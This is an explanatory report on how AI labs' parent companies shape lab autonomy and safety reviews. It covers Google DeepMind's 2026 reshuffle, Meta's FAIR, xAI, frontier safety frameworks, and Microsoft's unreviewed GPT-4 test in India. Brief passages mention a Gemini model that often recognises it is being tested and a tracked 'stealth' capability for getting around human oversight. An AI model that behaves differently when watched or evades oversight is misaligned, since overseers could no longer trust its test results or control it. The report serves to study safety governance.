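By August 2026 the app had more than 950 million monthly users. The head of the lab had gained control over how new models reached them, which is a large share of the authority over release. But he was also now responsible for a consumer business, and Pichai could judge him by its growth. A lab that only does research can ask its parent to wait ten years for results, but this is much harder for a lab that also runs one of the parent's main products.

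Kavukcuoglu's promotion in June 2025 also changed the reporting lines. He remained the lab's chief technology officer, under Hassabis, but Google also made him its chief AI architect, a new post in which he reported directly to Pichai, who could overrule Hassabis. Albergotti (2025) revealed the arrangement in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, and Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) drew on the same memo from Pichai. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Over the following months, some of the lab's other leaders found that they had less influence, and he became the central figure in Gemini's direction, according to four people who spoke to Cai (2026) for *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*.

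### The August 2026 changes at Google DeepMind

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped running the lab day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president, without the title of chief executive. In their messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis said the change would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of AGI and on science. Most staff learned of the change only when it became public.

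A chair usually leads a board of directors, which can often dismiss the chief executive. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned such a board at Google DeepMind. They said Hassabis would advise Kavukcuoglu and the lab's other leaders, and an Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that Hassabis would have few direct reports. Google said Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for the lab. Hassabis therefore gave up the authority to direct the lab's researchers, but he kept a good deal of influence through his reputation and his access to Pichai.

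The next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told an all-lab meeting that several nontechnical teams would leave Google DeepMind and join Google's corporate structure, according to two of Cai's sources. Nontechnical staff in a lab typically handle work such as recruitment, finance and communications. Once they report to a manager outside the lab, its head has to request work he could previously have assigned. Later in August, Google also moved the lab's responsibility team of about 90 people into the department that runs Google's lobbying, despite staff objections, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026).

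Many employees thought Google was absorbing the lab. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that power was moving from London to Mountain View and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Engineers also worried that the "firewall" between the lab and its parent was breaking down (Nolan, 2026, *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*). According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, some employees pointed to the lower title of the new leader, Kavukcuoglu, who was a senior vice president, whereas Hassabis had been a chief executive.

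A Google spokesperson disputed this, telling Nolan that power was not shifting to Mountain View, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. At the staff meeting, the leaders said day-to-day work would remain the same.

The title is the weakest part of the employees' case. "Chief executive of Google DeepMind" was a position within Google, and Pichai could overrule Hassabis when Hassabis held it. The transfer of the nontechnical teams is stronger evidence, because it took staff away from whoever ran the lab. The new leader, Kavukcuoglu, is also responsible for getting Gemini into Google's products, so he has less reason than Hassabis had to resist requests from the product teams. Google may still be right that most researchers continued the same projects, at least at first. But if the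 parent chooses the lab's leader and also makes him responsible for its products, research autonomy depends a great deal on what he wants.

Hassabis had also handed over some of this power himself. Two of Cai's sources said he passed much of the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting the project in 2023, and five said Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year before his promotion. One engineer told Nolan that he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini team's part of the office. Google replied that Hassabis was present and covered the working hours of both London and California. On this evidence, the August announcement partly formalised an existing arrangement.

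The departures on the same day may have mattered more to people doing research with no immediate commercial use. Dean left to start Discovery Loop with Oriol Vinyals, another of Gemini's technical leaders, and two colleagues. Google said this was unrelated to Hassabis's move. Some staff under the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research not directly involved in training Gemini, and Google did not immediately tell them what would happen to their projects. Dean told The New York Times, as Axios reported, that his new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests, which would be harder for a senior employee of a listed company to promise.

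### Chips, Cloud and Sergey Brin

Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and did not have enough of them for everyone. Google Cloud, which rents computing power and sells AI to other companies, had argued with Google DeepMind over how to divide them. Kavukcuoglu, the new leader, had already been the main contact at the lab for senior people in Cloud, and one of Cai's sources said they expected his appointment to ease the tension.

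In November Kavukcuoglu gave the Financial Times an interview, which appeared in Spanish in Acento as *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo*. As chief AI architect, he helps mediate disputes over scarce resources, particularly TPUs, which is an odd position because he also runs one of the groups that wants the chips. This could help the lab, since he knows exactly what a training run needs, or hurt it if he has to show the other departments that he is fair. Kavukcuoglu said the competition was not a zero-sum game. That is reasonable over several years, because cloud revenue can pay for more chips, but in any given week a chip serving a customer cannot also train a model.

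Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, holds no executive title but still influences the lab. He told hundreds of employees in April 2026 that the lab had to move faster, and he has used his standing as a founder to push resources towards areas such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, according to one of Cai's sources. Brin and Page together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, so a manager who ignores Brin's advice is taking a risk. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Brin works alongside the researchers every day and that this adds focus and motivation.

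### What the models' results can and cannot settle

By the time of the reorganisation, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates. Three engineers blamed the delays on Google giving coding too low a priority. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model was behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind had no chance of returning to the frontier.

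These judgements were soon out of date. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google's new model had tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 on the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Google's previous model of the same class had scored 30. Four weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It also came second on a separate index of coding agents, where Google had been weak. Only selected users had access to the model at that point.

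The dates suggest that the new management was not responsible for the recovery. Argon appeared eight weeks after Kavukcuoglu took over, and Hassabis had already mentioned Gemini 4 in his farewell memo. Kavukcuoglu said in November that the lab had identified the necessary investments six or seven months earlier, which would be April or May, when Hassabis was still chief executive. The recovery is therefore poor evidence that closer control by Google improved the models. For the same reason, the summer delays are poor evidence that DeepMind had too much autonomy, particularly as four of Cai's sources also blamed Google's bureaucracy for slow releases.

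The recovery makes it less likely that Google was giving up on building leading models, as some observers had wondered in August. Kavukcuoglu called being at the frontier "priority zero", according to the English quotations in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). Google had tightened its hold on the lab because it wanted the lab's main product to succeed, so researchers working on something else had the most to fear.

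### FAIR's moves within Meta

FAIR was a department of Meta from the start, so it had no separate board or shares. Its independence came from custom. It chose long-term research problems, published its results and in many ways resembled a university department.

In June 2022 Meta broke up the central AI organisation that included FAIR (Meta, 2022). Most of the other teams went to the product groups, because a central organisation had struggled to integrate its work deeply into the products. FAIR went to Reality Labs Research, in the part of the company that makes virtual reality headsets. Meta assured its staff that FAIR's "mission and charter will remain unchanged", including its commitment to open science. But Meta had written the charter and could change it. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg moved FAIR again, this time to the part of the company building generative AI products.

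The largest change came in 2025. Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed people inside and outside the company that April, and in the summer Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs. He brought in Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, as part of a deal in which Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale. *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* (Glover, 2025) describes how Wang divided the new organisation into four teams in August. One was FAIR, and another, TBD Lab, would train the largest models under Wang.

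Under Wang's memo, Rob Fergus, who ran FAIR, and Yann LeCun, its chief scientist, would report to Wang. LeCun had previously reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. FAIR would become an "innovation engine" whose research fed directly into TBD Lab's training runs, so TBD Lab's needs would help determine FAIR's goals. At about the same time, Meta froze hiring in Superintelligence Labs, and nobody could join from outside or transfer from elsewhere in Meta without Wang's approval.

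Wang had a reasonable case. Meta was spending enormous sums on AI and its models had fallen behind, while some of its best researchers were working on problems that might not help for many years. He admitted that reorganisations were disruptive but thought the right structure would bring superintelligence sooner. But Meta kept changing the structure. Glover counted this as its fourth AI overhaul in less than six months, and a researcher planning a three-year project could hardly have known who would judge it at the end.

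In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams in Superintelligence Labs, but none from TBD Lab. Wang told employees that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. That is often true in a large organisation, but it also mattered who would lose their say, and the choice of teams showed Wang's priorities.

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found a company. He had run FAIR until 2018 and had then been Meta's chief AI scientist, a prominent post with little managerial power. He said publicly that he wanted to continue his work on systems that understand the physical world, remember and plan, and that an independent company could do more with it because many of its uses lay outside Meta's commercial interests. He thanked Zuckerberg and said that Meta would be a partner.

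LeCun was blunter in an interview with the Financial Times published in January 2026. He said Wang learned quickly but had no experience of research or of what attracts and repels researchers. Asked about reporting to Wang, LeCun replied, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." He also thought the people Meta had hired to work on superintelligence were committed to large language models, which he considered a dead end for achieving it.

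The two explanations are compatible, since both involve a disagreement about goals, though LeCun had reasons to slant each of them. In November he was describing Meta as a future partner, and by January he was promoting a company built on the idea that Meta had chosen the wrong approach. Under Wang's plan, FAIR's work would support the training of large language models. LeCun could either help with a project he did not believe in or work at the edge of an organisation devoted to it, which made his position uncomfortable even without a ban on his research. Meta was entitled to decide how to spend its own money, even if LeCun turns out to be right about the science.

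### xAI and an owner on both sides

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, when Elon Musk ran both companies. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and xAI's shareholders received SpaceX shares in exchange for their own. Musk's main argument for the deal was that AI would need so much electricity that data centres should go into space, and that SpaceX could launch them.

Operational autonomy is hard to measure at xAI because Musk was both the head of the lab and the chief executive. At Google and Meta, different people hold those roles, so it makes sense to ask how much freedom the head of the lab has from the chief executive. Musk could give xAI's lab more chips than a cautious parent would allow, or cancel its main project at short notice, and in neither case would another executive have had the job of speaking for the lab.

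Other shareholders did have separate interests in the merger. At those valuations, xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined company. If the deal had valued xAI at $150 billion instead, they would have received about 13%. Investors who owned shares in only one of the two companies had good reason to care about the difference. But a shareholder's objection to the price does not protect researchers' choice of projects or the time they have for safety tests. Musk later turned xAI from a separate company into a division of SpaceX, without any public sign of a dispute between lab and parent.

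Researchers could still object by leaving. Two of xAI's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced within two weeks of the merger that they were leaving, and several engineers left around the same time. Musk said he had reorganised the company to make it work faster and that this had meant parting with some people. Former employees told The Verge that month that staff had grown disillusioned with xAI's neglect of safety, and one called safety a "dead org" there. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job and that he saw no use for a separate department to reassure outsiders.

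The former employees were anonymous and may have left on bad terms, so their account of the safety team needs support from other evidence. Musk's reply provides little, though he does not claim in it that xAI had a strong safety team. His argument has some merit, because a safety department can lead everyone else to stop thinking about safety. But it is weak when an engineer thinks a model is unsafe and Musk wants to release it, because Musk himself headed xAI. An engineer at Google DeepMind could at least try to persuade the head of the lab to take the matter to Pichai.

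## Safety review: who can stop a release

Most large labs carry out safety reviews, in which they examine a model's risks before training it further, releasing it or selling it. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe may therefore not have to win the argument alone. The reviewers' power depends on what happens when they find a problem and someone more senior wants to go ahead anyway.

In the weakest kind of review, testers send their results to the executive in charge of the release, who can act on them or ignore them. A slightly stronger review requires the executive to answer the findings in writing before going ahead, which leaves a record in the executive's name but doesn't prevent the release. Reviewers with more power can delay a release until they finish a test or a fixed period runs out, and those with a veto can stop it.

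Take again the hypothetical model that helped with breaking into a hospital's network in 3 of 50 attempts. If its testers can only inform the executive, she can read the figure and launch the next day. If she has to answer them, she must explain why a 6% success rate is acceptable, which she may find harder than she expected. If the testers can impose a three-week delay, they can run another 1,000 attempts. If the model succeeds in 60 of those, the problem is clearly real, but she can still launch when the delay ends. Only a veto lets the testers hold the model back until the engineers have fixed it.

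Companies seldom state which of these powers their reviewers have, but it is usually clear from who starts the review, who sees the model and when, who makes the final decision, and who finds out if someone overrules the reviewers. A product team that has to request a review can avoid bad news by not asking for one. Testers who receive the model two days before launch will miss problems they could have found over several months. An executive whose bonus depends on the launch date may read a doubtful result more generously than a colleague with nothing to gain.

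Who learns of an override is especially important in a lab with a parent company, where a veto is usually delegated authority that the chief executive can take back. The chief executive has less to lose by overriding the reviewers if only a few people will hear of it than if the board of directors, a regulator or the public will find out.

### Google's framework and its unnamed decision-maker

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) is a public document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and AI that speeds up or automates AI research. Lower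 "tracked" levels cover harm that is significant but not severe.

Google runs tests to see how close a model is to a critical level. It sets alert thresholds slightly below these levels so that it has time to prepare. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses the danger and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. It then estimates the remaining risk. If the model has reached a critical level, the developers must also write a safety case, an argument with evidence that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google may release the model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk.

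Google must assess a new frontier model before its first external release, whether or not a product manager wants it to. For later versions of the same model, Google decides whether the changes are large enough to require another full assessment. It may also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance function agrees. Google classed restricted releases in its biosecurity work as low-risk, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

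Outsiders have no right to see the model. Google may involve outside experts "as needed" and governments "where appropriate", so it decides whom to involve and how much access to give them.

The framework does not identify the governance function that makes the final decision. In the one-paragraph section on governance, Google describes its internal structure as well established and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. Version 2.0 (2025) named three bodies as examples of those that would approve a response plan, but the names had been removed by April 2026. The three were DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 2.0's wording allowed any one of them to act, so a reader could not tell whether the lab or its parent would decide.

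The Responsibility and Safety Council still existed in early 2026. Google DeepMind described it on its *Responsibility & Safety* page as a longstanding internal group that evaluated the lab's research, projects and collaborations. Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility, chaired the council. Google does not assign it the governance function in version 3.1, though the council would be an obvious candidate.

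There is no rule on overrides either. An executive who sits on the governance function, or appoints its members, may not need a formal override to get a release approved. Google aims to tell government authorities when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. But if the governance function has accepted the safeguards as adequate, Google could reasonably regard the risk as mitigated and not disclose any internal disagreement.

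On paper, Google has a veto, and King described it as one in July 2026. She told Axios that if a model were reaching a critical level without appropriate safeguards, "then we would not be launching". She added that no model had reached that point.

The standard for using the veto is flexible, however. In judging whether a risk is acceptable, Google may consider which models other companies have already released. Suppose a new Gemini model would enable ten additional serious cyberattacks a year if no comparable model existed. If a rival's model already gives attackers most of the same help, releasing Gemini might add only one. Google could reasonably conclude that withholding it would achieve little. But if four companies all reason this way, they will release four dangerous models soon after the first company does, and the first release will weaken a reviewer's case for stopping the second.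 Google acknowledges part of this problem, writing that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt similar ones.

The veto also applies mainly to release. Google requires safeguards against customer misuse before it offers a model outside the company, but not before it trains the model further or uses it internally. For models that could automate AI research or evade human control, it also reviews high-risk internal uses, but not further training. The lab could therefore continue to make a model more capable after its release was blocked.

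### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft, Meta and xAI have published frameworks too. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve frameworks, including these three, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds that they share features such as capability thresholds. Companies with the same thresholds can still give the final decision on a release to people in very different roles.

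Microsoft is the clearest about who decides. Under its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff send a recommendation and test results from before and after adding safeguards to the executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme. Those officers or their delegates make the final decision. This places the decision with the parent's managers rather than the head of the lab, which gives some protection against a lab's bias toward its own model. Because the officers can delegate, it is hard to know how senior the person who approves a particular release will be.

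Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in the same month, has stricter consequences. Meta commits to stop developing a model if it poses a critical risk that Meta cannot reduce, and to withhold a model rated "high" risk. Researchers from inside and outside the company contribute to the assessment, but unnamed senior decision-makers review it and choose the rating, which largely determines what happens to the model. Meta also considers whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's earlier release could make a lower rating easier to justify, much as it could make a risk more acceptable at Google.

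In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI relied more on numbers. One condition for release was that a model answer fewer than 5% of a set of questions about restricted subjects. Such a limit leaves less room for argument than a judgement about acceptable risk, because a model that answers 8 of 100 questions fails regardless of its launch date. But people still choose the questions and can change the limit, and Musk could overrule them.

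None of these frameworks binds the company that wrote it, because the company can rewrite it. Google has published four versions of its framework in less than two years. Frequent revision is sensible while the science is changing, since a rule from 2024 may well be useless in 2026, but a clause that a reviewer relies on today may be gone before the next model is ready.

### The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

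In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, the document that describes a model's training, abilities and risks. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that leading AI companies had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023 and again when they agreed to a G7 code of conduct. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had also signed commitments that included public transparency.

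Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release, that it had tested the model internally, and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. Waiting was partly reasonable, because a developer may learn a lot from early users and a report on an unfinished model can soon be out of date. But the public was already using the model, and the experimental label did not reduce its ability to help someone with a cyberattack.

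Google published a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in April, weeks after releasing the model. One expert on AI governance called the report "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Fortune had asked whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model. Google's spokesperson did not address the question, although Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

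The episode shows that whoever approved the release did not have to wait for a public report. The internal reviewers may still have had a veto, and they may have examined the model thoroughly and been satisfied. Outsiders could not tell, which made the review weaker in one respect. If the testers had objected and been overruled, nobody outside Google would have had a document that gave them reason to suspect it.

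The 2026 framework exempts only low-risk releases to limited groups, so Google could not avoid an assessment by calling a public release experimental. The framework still sets no deadline for publishing the results. Google's practice had improved before the 2026 framework. In November 2025, the month it launched Gemini 3 Pro, it published a *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*. The report covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and manipulation, and included an exploratory look at misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

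### Moving the testers to global affairs

In late August 2026, Google announced in an internal email that it would move its 90-person responsibility team to global affairs, the lobbying and public policy department. Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal saw the email and reported the change, as Shopifreaks noted. The move was due to take effect in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Most of the other published accounts repeat the same few facts, so they add little evidence.

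The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. Much of this work supports decisions about release, though the team's exact role in those decisions is not public. Its leader, King, told Axios in July that Google would not launch a dangerous model without safeguards.

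Staff told their managers that the team would become less independent and would see less of what the Gemini developers were building. They also feared being less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Some asked to join research groups staying in the lab, and Google turned them down, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reported.

According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, King assured the team that the direction of its work would not change, that it would keep its access to DeepMind and to computing power, and that its headcount would stay the same. She also said that publishing research outside the company would remain important and that Google would support it. Google explained the move by saying that bringing its responsibility teams closer together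 would give them more influence over the safety of its models and products.

The staff's fear about access is understandable given how such tests work. Suppose the Gemini team decides in May to let a model search scientific papers by itself. A tester who eats lunch with the developers may hear of the plan that week and design a biological test that includes the search tool. A tester in another department may test the model without the tool, find nothing alarming and learn about the tool only in August. Both had permission to use the model, but the second tester didn't know to ask for the search tool. The formal access King promised would not fully replace what testers learn by talking with developers.

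Independence is more complicated, because the team had not been independent before. Its members worked under Kavukcuoglu, who is responsible for Google's products and so has reasons to want a quick and favourable result. In principle, moving the testers out of his organisation could make it easier for them to deliver bad news. Banks separate their risk managers from their traders for a similar reason.

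Google moved the testers into a lobbying department, which has its own interest in what they find. If Google's lobbyists are telling a legislature that a strict law on biological risks is unnecessary, a finding that Gemini can help with a dangerous pathogen is awkward for them, particularly if the testers want to publish it. Without suppressing anything, the head of global affairs could ask for another month of checking or suggest a different priority for next year. A separate department reporting to the board's audit committee would have given the testers distance from the developers without this second conflict.

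The refusal to let people stay fits King's promise to keep the headcount, because a team that lost thirty specialists in its first week could hardly do the same work. But it also meant that employees who thought the new arrangement unsound had to accept it or resign. If many resign, the promise will mean less, since a new recruit cannot immediately replace someone who has tested several generations of Gemini.

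Google moved some of its safety staff out of the lab, but teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security remained, according to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*. The article is an anonymous summary and a weak source. If it is right, some people inside the lab can still raise concerns about a model while it is in training.

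### The reason Google gave in 2024

Two years earlier, in April 2024, Google had moved people in the opposite direction when Pichai transferred the responsible-AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He expected this to clarify responsibility and accountability and to strengthen the exchange of information between those who worked on models, products and users.

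Staff made nearly the same argument against the 2026 move. If testers worked better near the developers in 2024, Google needed to explain what had changed. The benefits of bringing its responsibility teams together do not address the concern about distance from the models. King's assurance of continued access suggests that she, at least, still thought closeness was valuable.

The reversal was only partial. In the same 2024 memo, Pichai said that Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to Trust and Safety, where it was investing in more AI testing. Trust and Safety was already part of global affairs. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that Google had divided a group of about 30 people that reviewed projects against its AI principles, moving 90% of them to Trust and Safety and leaving 10% in place. The group's founder, Jen Gennai, had just left her post as its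 leader.

From 2024, Google had responsibility staff in both the lab and global affairs, and in 2026 it moved many more of them to global affairs. A division in which the lab tests models and global affairs checks finished products for abuse is defensible, but CBRN testing fits it badly because the results are most useful while developers can still change the model. In both years, Google's management decided where the reviewers would work and whom they would answer to. The reviewers could object to these decisions but could not block them, despite any veto they held over models.

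### Gemini 4 Argon, the first big release after the move

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, about four weeks after the transfer. Kavukcuoglu wrote that such advanced capabilities required a gradual release, and Google offered the model to the US government first, according to 24ur's *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*. It planned to gather testers' comments before releasing the model to the public. Google and other companies had signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump the day before the announcement.

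Kantrowitz, in *Sundar Pichai*, quotes the chief executive as saying that Google "took a bit longer" with one model than with its others, "given its capabilities". Google was therefore willing to accept some delay for safety, even though it badly needed the model after a poor summer. But Pichai supported this delay, and it is much harder to learn whether King's team, or anyone else, could have imposed one against his wishes.

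In its published 217-page safety report, Google said it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information. It also could not rule this out for a tracked level on stealth, the ability to get around human oversight. King had said in July, less than three months earlier, that no model had reached a critical level. Google released Argon after adding safeguards.

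The careful phrase "cannot rule out approaching" matters because a model that has reached a critical level needs a safety case before release, while one that is only approaching it may not. Whoever decides which description applies therefore has some control over how demanding the review will be. Reviewers who make that decision could require a safety case whenever they were in doubt, and it would be useful to know whether Google's did.

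The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, welcomed the length of Google's report but found it frustrating. He often could not tell what a score meant, and he thought Google had switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. Google's statement that its adversarial test results met the required launch thresholds did not reassure him. Argon was much more likely than earlier models to recognise that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Mowshowitz thought the leading labs' practical decisions had been reasonable so far, but noted that none would make firm commitments.

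The report is evidence that detailed work on weapons and cyberattacks continued after the transfer, but it reveals little about the transfer's lasting effects, because the team must have done much of the testing while it was still in the lab. Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa signed Google's public account of the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Dragan has led research on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, so the lab evidently still had a prominent role in safety work. Models developed entirely after September 2026 will provide better evidence on King's assurances, as will whether her team keeps publishing results that are inconvenient for Google's lobbyists.

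### Meta's automated product reviews

Meta has gone further than Google, whose reorganisation changed where reviewers worked, by removing people from some of its product reviews. NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of risks to privacy and society. These reviews cover new features, algorithm updates and other changes to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. They are separate from the frontier framework, under which Meta assesses its most capable models for catastrophic risks.

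Under the old system, human reviewers had to approve a change before a team could send it to billions of users, which gave them something close to a veto. Under the new system, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team then confirms that it has met them. A person examines the change only if it involves new kinds of risk or the product team asks for help.

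Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. This is a reasonable aim. If reviewers handle 1,000 changes a month and 900 are trivial, automating those 900 could give them ten times as long for each of the others. But according to NPR, Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content.

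The AI system can in theory block a launch, but it has to rely on questionnaire answers from the product team, which wants to launch. Suppose a team adding a chatbot feature answers "no" when asked whether teenagers are likely to use it. The team may believe this because it designed the feature for small businesses. The AI system approves the change, and nobody whose job is to protect teenagers sees it. A human reviewer who knew that a similar feature had become popular with teenagers might have questioned the answer.

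## A safety board shared by two companies: Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI and its business partner, but not its parent. Its stake fell from about 27% in October 2025 to 24% in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), and it cannot appoint or overrule OpenAI's leaders. The case is still relevant because the two companies agreed on a common safety review for their most capable models, and Microsoft then made one of those models available to users without completing the review. At Google or Meta, a chief executive can settle disagreements among the people involved in a safety review, but no one had that authority over both Microsoft and OpenAI.

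### The Deployment Safety Board

In a statement dated 26 October 2023 for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it and OpenAI had established the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, before any law required one. Together they defined capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one goes to the board for review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment means building a model into another product, as Microsoft does when it puts an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing.

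Staff prepare detailed files for the board on how the companies have identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The files cover adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and sometimes evaluations by outsiders. The review also includes a search for abilities the developers may not have known about. Microsoft then separately reviews the finished product, including its filters and other safeguards, so a model could fail at this stage even after passing the joint review.

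Microsoft said the companies had used the joint process for several models, including GPT-4. It did not name the board's members or explain what happens when the two companies disagree. It is therefore unclear whether each company can veto a release, or whether the company that owns the product decides and the other company's members only advise.

In principle, a joint board has an advantage over anything DeepMind obtained from Google, because neither company should be able to rewrite or abolish it without the other's consent. Whether it is binding in practice depends on how one company responds when the other ignores the board.

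### GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them which model they were using. OpenAI had shared the model with Microsoft that summer and did not release it to the public until March 2023. The fullest account is an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in The New Yorker in April 2026. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises their findings that OpenAI advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board.

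OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed them for many hours without mentioning it. As Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, left the meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes this passage of the New Yorker article. It also quotes Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, saying that the missing review was "just kind of completely ignored".

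The accounts differ in some details. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Farrow and Marantz call the model an early version of ChatGPT and write that Microsoft had not completed a required review, so a review may have begun. Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Both statements could be true if the staff who gave the advice did not tell their superiors or did not know that Microsoft had gone ahead. It is also unclear when Altman found out. An earlier report, which Windows Central covered, also stated that he attended the meeting and did not share the information. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

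Microsoft changed its account of the tests. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature, based on "earlier models", in India in late 2020. That was probably accurate about how the tests began, but it omitted that GPT-4 had since been added. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, later told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft has since confirmed that they did. The confirmation settles which model Microsoft used. It is stronger evidence than any of the anonymous accounts because it contradicts the company's earlier position.

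The board was supposed to examine models before they reached users, and people in India were already using the one Microsoft was testing. Microsoft may have regarded the test as an experiment, not a release, and thought that the joint review could wait. Google used similar reasoning in 2025 when it released an experimental model without a model card.

### The testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Several people who had worked at OpenAI testified about its safety reviews in the spring of 2026, in a lawsuit brought by Musk. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, claimed it had abandoned its charitable mission and sought $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for OpenAI's charitable arm. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in Oakland, California, on 7 May.

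Campbell cited the Indian test as an example of a safety process that had failed. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said GPT-4 did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

The purpose of the review supports her argument. Suppose two companies skip the board for ten models in a row because their engineers consider each one harmless, and they are right about nine. The tenth can help someone make a pathogen, but nobody knows because the board never reviewed it. If engineers could skip the review whenever they felt confident, it would catch only the dangers they already suspected. GPT-4's relative harmlessness is therefore a poor excuse for the breach, though it does mean the damage should not be exaggerated.

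Mowshowitz thinks the test did some lasting harm, because the behaviour of Microsoft's chatbot, code-named Sydney, entered the training data for later models. This is possible, but the publicity after Bing's worldwide launch must have produced far more text about Sydney than a few complaints from India.

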